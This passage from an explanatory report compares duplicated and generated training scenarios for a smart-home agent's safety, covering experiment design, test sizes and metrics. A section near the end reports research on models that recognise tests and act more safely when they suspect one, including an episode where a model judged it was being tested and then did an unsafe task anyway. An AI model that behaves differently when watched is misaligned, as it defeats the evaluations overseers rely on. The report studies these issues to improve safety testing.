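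Automatic checks often leave some variants that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. In the earlier case, 36 faulty variants made up 9% of the category's draws. Suppose the checker marks 100 of the 360 variants as doubtful, including 27 of the faulty ones. Giving the doubtful variants half weight lowers the faulty share to 6.4%. Discarding them lowers it to 3% but also removes 73 sound variants.

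The doubtful group is also the best place to spend the review budget. Reviewing 90 variants at random would find about 9 of the 36 faults, while reviewing 90 doubtful ones would find about 24 for the same price. Zheng and colleagues regenerate their borderline groups once, a cheaper step that a developer could take before paying an expert.

Developers can also adjust weights during training based on the model's results. Zheng and colleagues' guard model tended to judge safe actions as unsafe, so in RL they gave more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the model was getting wrong more often. They also gave more weight to the rarer class, within fixed limits. This reduced the accuracy gap between the classes to 8 points, compared with 13 under ordinary GRPO. A developer could weight harm categories the same way, so that the device category counts for more only while the agent does worse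 on it than on the others.

Looking for existing data to borrow is worthwhile before generating anything. Zheng and colleagues' model was weak on openly harmful requests, so they added 1,000 examples from another guard model's dataset to their 4,000 RL examples. F1 rose by 7.8 points on the relevant test and fell by 0.2 on another. They didn't test whether repeating their own examples would have done as well.

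### A smaller share

The developer can also avoid much of the cost by giving the category less than 3.9% of the draws. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a varying number of safety examples from a pool of 2,483. They compared choosing the safety examples at random with drawing refusals of harmful requests evenly from each harm category. The table gives the average harm score of the model's answers to 700 harmful prompts, from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severe).

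| Safety examples added | Increase in data | Random examples | Refusals spread across categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 0.25% | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 0.75% | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 1.25% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 2.5% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Choosing which examples to add helped most when around 100 to 150 were added, and hardly at all from 500 on. Pham and colleagues report in their abstract that 0.05% more data cut harm by up to 41%. The 41% matches a fall in harm score from 2.37 to 1.39 in their results, but that took 100 examples added to 20,000, which is 0.5%. It also comes from choosing refusals by their similarity to reference examples of each harm, rather than spreading them evenly, and they ran that method only once at each size. With 150 examples, it scored 1.44, slightly worse than with 100. It is safer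 to expect a cut of about a third, the average for evenly spread refusals at 100 examples.

Pham and colleagues got nearly all of their improvement from the first 500 examples, and over-refusal grew as they added more. Refusing an openly harmful request is much easier to learn than noticing what an unlabelled plug powers, so the device category may need more examples. Pham and colleagues also chose from a pool of more than two thousand examples, which a developer with 40 seeds doesn't have.

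Still, a smaller share costs little to try because it needs no variants. With 200 device draws per pass, about 2% of the total, each seed appears five times per pass and 15 times over three passes, which is under a cap of 16. The developer can pay for variants later if the agent still fails in unfamiliar homes.

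## How can a team test which option works better?

To find out whether variants prevent failures that repetition doesn't, a team can train two copies of the same agent, one on repeated scenarios and one on variants, and compare the results. No published study seems to have done this for agent safety. The test scenarios account for most of the cost and most of the ways to get a wrong answer.

### Five mixtures from one checkpoint

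Every training run starts from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) and uses one of five mixtures. Each pass has 10,360 draws, the same number as a pass with duplication in the running example.

| Mixture | Device draws per pass | Other draws per pass | Device share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40 seeds once | 10,320 | 0.4% |
| Duplicated | 40 seeds ten times | 9,960 | 3.9% |
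| Loss-weighted | 40 seeds once, at weight 10.4 | 10,320 | 3.9% |
| Variants | 40 seeds and 360 variants once | 9,960 | 3.9% |
| Half and half | 40 seeds five times, 200 variants once | 9,960 | 3.9% |

The unchanged and loss-weighted mixtures have only 40 device draws, so the developer fills the other 360 places with random repeats from the rest of the pool. Otherwise these agents would get fewer updates, and longer training can look like a better method, as it did in the patent study. The weight of 10.4 comes from solving

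40w / (10,320 + 40w) = 400 / 10,360.

The responses for the seeds and the variants also have to match in quality, since Kutasov and colleagues got most of their improvement from better responses. If a strong model wrote the trajectories for the variants and a weaker one wrote those for the seeds, the experiment would mostly compare the two models. One model should write both, and benign counterparts should make up the same share of the device draws in every mixture.

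Two training runs on the same mixture will also differ, because the order of the data is random and, in RL, so are the agent's attempts. Suppose this randomness alone makes the rate of harmful actions vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With R runs per mixture, the difference between two mixtures then has a standard error of 4 × √(2/R) points, which is 5.7 points for one run each and 2.5 points for five. Adding test scenarios doesn't reduce this error. Rad and colleagues checked their gains by resampling the test set 1,000 times, which accounts for luck in the choice of test items but not in training.

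Training each of the five mixtures five times takes 25 runs. If the budget allows, each run with variants should get a newly generated set, since one set may be unusually good or bad. The developer should also choose the main comparison, duplication against variants, before seeing any results, because testing all ten pairs of mixtures at the usual 5% level gives nearly a 30% chance of finding at least one false difference.

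### Keeping families of scenarios together

A seed, its variants, its benign counterparts and any rewordings form a family, and the whole family has to go either into training or into the test. If the oxygen seed were in training and the version set in a rented flat were in the test, an agent that had only learned to leave a plug on when its notes mention breathing would pass.

*The Synthetic Imputation Approach* (Timoneda, 2025) gives an idea of how much near-copies in the validation data can inflate a score. A classifier trained to recognise nostalgia in sentences from political manifestos scored an F1 of 0.822 with all 151 real nostalgic sentences. Timoneda then kept only 50 of them and added 101 near-copies, made by blanking out some of the words and having a model fill the gaps. The F1 rose to 0.982. The classifier had only a third of the real examples, so it is very unlikely to have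 learned more about nostalgia. Timoneda attributes the higher score to the added texts, which were so alike that the classifier could easily recognise them in the validation data.

Texts that GPT-4o wrote when told to change the content and sentence structure inflated the score much less. The score was 0.851 with 50 real sentences and 0.829 with 75, and Timoneda concludes that 75 real sentences plus generated ones are as good as the full set. But the validation data seem to have included generated texts here too, so the 0.829 may be somewhat inflated.

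A team needs to split its real scenarios into training and test sets before generating new ones. Timoneda prompted GPT-4o with five randomly chosen real texts at a time, so a new text couldn't be cleanly assigned to either set afterward, because its five sources could fall in both.

Splitting by family probably matters more for safety than for ordinary skill. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate GPT-5.2 on tasks in customer-management software. One version of GPT-5.2 had safety rules, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, and the other had none. On tasks from training, the Llama model imitated both versions about equally well, with an error of 16.5 for the version with rules and 15.8 for the one without. On new tasks, the errors rose to 25.9 and 16.9.

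This error measures distance from the teacher's output, not harm. Slutzky and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that the safe action can change more sharply from task to task than the merely effective one, which they prove for a simple control problem. That fits the device category, where one line in the notes determines which plug the agent may cut. A test that used new trajectories of old tasks would have missed the gap.

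Even a clean split can leave the same generator's style in both the training and test scenarios. *GuardNet* (2026), a detector for prompt injection, did well on data like its training data, but an early version scored an F1 of only 0.46 on an outside collection. Some test scenarios should therefore come from a different author. *BELLS-O* (2026), which tests systems that screen what users send to language models, aims to build each harm category from 30% hand-written examples, 40% from existing datasets and 30% synthetic examples, which it paraphrases to hide their generator's style. A device test could use similar proportions, with the hand-written part coming from people who have never seen the 40 seeds. If variants beat duplication only on the synthetic part, the agent has probably learned a template.

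### How many test scenarios are enough?

Suppose the trained agent causes no harm in 40 independent test scenarios. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 7.2%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of tests, gives 7.5%. So an agent with a perfect score on 40 scenarios could still cut power to the wrong plug in one home out of fourteen.

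Comparing two mixtures takes more. The number of independent scenarios needed for each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false differences to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

| True failure rates | Independent scenarios per mixture |
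|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 60 |
| 15% and 5% | 140 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |

The developer can test with fewer scenarios by giving every agent the same ones, because only the scenarios where two agents' results differ count toward the comparison. Suppose only the agent trained on duplicates fails on 11% of scenarios, only the agent trained on variants fails on 1%, and both fail on 4%. Their failure rates are 15% and 5%, and about 90 scenarios are enough to detect the difference.

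Related test scenarios count for less than independent ones, by the same formula for the effective number as in training. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether agents notice risks, has 1,249 items made from 157 recorded runs, or about eight per run. At a similarity of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 280 independent items. For the device test, 77 new families with ten versions each would be equivalent to 140 independent scenarios at that similarity. At $200 for a human-written seed and $5 for a variant, the families would cost about $18,900, compared with $28,000 for 140 independent scenarios. Either test set would cost at least ten times as much as the training variants, which cost $1,800.

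A test can be large overall but include too few rare cases to measure performance on them. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, trained a model to classify the human errors behind aircraft accidents, and used GPT-5 to write extra reports for three rare categories. They sensibly kept the generated reports out of the test, which had about 100 real reports, with only about ten places set aside for the three rare categories. A perfect score on ten reports would still be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 26%. They also didn't train a model without the generated reports, so we can't tell how much those reports contributed to the gains.

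A developer can run the comparison with less work by making a common category artificially rare. The developer takes a category with thousands of scenarios, such as leaked data, hides all but 40, and trains on the five mixtures using only those 40. The hidden scenarios can then supply a test set of almost any size. A sixth mixture can include 360 of the hidden scenarios to show how much real examples would have helped.

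A model probably knows far more about leaked passwords than about medical devices from pretraining, so this approach may make repetition look better than it would for the device category. Thinning several categories is worthwhile because the answer may differ between them. Kanchi and colleagues tried generated data on seven security tasks, and most generators failed to help on three of them, which had problems such as noisy labels or overlapping classes.

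### What to measure

An agent that refuses everything would score well if the developer measured only the rate of harmful actions, so the developer needs several measures. The limits in the table are suggestions, and the developer should settle on final limits before training.

| Measure | Formula or rule |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions in the device category | H = runs with a forbidden event at any step ÷ all runs on hazardous device scenarios |
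| Over-refusal | O = runs that refuse or skip the permitted action ÷ all runs on benign counterparts; at most 5 points above the unchanged mixture |
| Conduct in other categories | Harmful runs ÷ all runs in those categories; at most 2 points above the unchanged mixture |
| General ability | Harmless tool tasks completed ÷ tasks attempted; at most 2 points below the unchanged mixture |
| Memorization | H on seeds with swapped facts minus H on the original seeds; should be close to zero |

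The best mixture is the one with the lowest H among those that stay within the limits. Checking the 2-point limits requires large tests. Telling a failure rate of 12% from one of 10% takes about 3,800 scenarios per mixture, so the developer will probably have to pool the other categories. A pooled rate can hide a bad result in one category, so it is worth also checking each category's rate, at least as a warning sign.

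The developer should also report H separately for scenarios with and without a safe way to do what the user asked. *AURA-Eval* stops a recorded run at the critical moment and asks a model for the next step. Frontier models acted unsafely on 5–7% of items when a safe way existed and on 27–40% when none did. The oxygen scenario has a safe way to complete the task, and a test made only of such scenarios would probably be too easy.

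### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave well because it has worked out that someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. In each of three commercial families, the newest model did best. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend reporting such scores alongside safety results.

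Generated variants and generated tests tend to look alike, so an agent trained on 360 variants may learn to be careful in any home that looks simulated. It would then beat the agent trained on duplicates in the tests, but lose that advantage in a real home.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models in chat and in control of simulated robots, checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it seemed to suspect one and in 39% of the others, and two other open models showed the same tendency. But the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test, guessed that refusing might be the right answer, and then did the unsafe task anyway. Donnelly, Chapple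 and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite work in which adding or removing remarks about being tested barely changed the answers of open models.

Counting these remarks isn't enough, because models can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

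Reading the model's internal state doesn't solve this yet either. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried for reading internal states could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were not reliable.

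In the device experiment, the developer can show each trained agent its test transcripts shuffled together with ordinary smart-home logs, ask which are tests, and compare how well the agents tell them apart (AUROC) across mixtures. The logs should come from the same agent, or at least the same model family, because Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that which model produced the real-use transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in scores.

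The developer can also rerun some test scenarios with more realistic surroundings, such as a device list copied from a real home and weeks of routine message history. If harmful actions rise much more for the agent trained on variants than for the agent trained on duplicates, part of the first agent's advantage came from recognising the test.

### What published comparisons found

The 2022 paper *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* describes how OpenAI researchers used generated examples to help a content moderation classifier with rare categories such as self-harm. It reports that adding twice as many generated examples as labelled ones, without cleaning them, made the classifier worse.

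In *ToxiGAN*, Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) make the most direct comparison of duplicated and generated examples. They took four sets of hateful and ordinary messages from Twitter, Gab, Discord and Reddit, kept half of the training examples, and replaced the other half with copies, generated texts or, as an ideal case, the real examples they had removed. They trained two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, five times on each mixture. The table gives the average F1 on hateful classes, in per cent.

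| What replaced the missing half | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| Copies of the remaining hateful texts | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| Paraphrases | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Texts by Mistral, written from a category description | 44.4 | 46.6 |
| Texts by Mistral, written from five examples | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| Texts by GPT-4.1 nano | 42.7 | 45.6 |
| Texts by ToxiGAN, the researchers' own generator | 46.7 | 48.4 |
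| The real examples | 46.4 | 48.8 |

Real examples added only 2.4 points, which leaves little room for one method to do much better than another. Copies added 0.6 points with one classifier and 0.2 with the other, while texts written from five examples added 1.5 with both. Texts from GPT-4.1 nano did worse than adding nothing, perhaps because its safety training made it write milder text. Across the eight pairings of dataset and classifier, texts written from five examples did better than copies in five, the same in one and worse in two.

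Li, Fillies and Paschke matched the amount of added data and tested on real messages, which are two of the most important controls. But they report only averages over five runs, so readers can't tell whether a one-point gap is due to chance. On one Twitter dataset, every method that produced new texts scored higher with BERT than the real examples did, which is hard to explain if the scores are accurate to a point or two.

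The test messages also came from the same datasets as the training messages. The study included no loss-weighted mixture and no check for memorization. Duplication was mild, with roughly two copies of each hateful text instead of ten. With only a quarter of one dataset, the generator's lead over copies was larger, so the gap between variants and duplication could be wider for a category with as few examples as the device one.

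A study of simulated driving comes closer to agents, though it used no generated variants. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trained driving agents by RL on between 10 and 50,000 scenarios, each a road layout with starting positions and speeds, while keeping the reward and the reference data on human driving the same. Without the human reference data, the agents caused collisions in 14% of cases after training on 10 scenarios and in 0.5–1% after training on 50,000. The scenarios came from real driving records, so the result suggests how much distinct situations can help when none of them is faulty.
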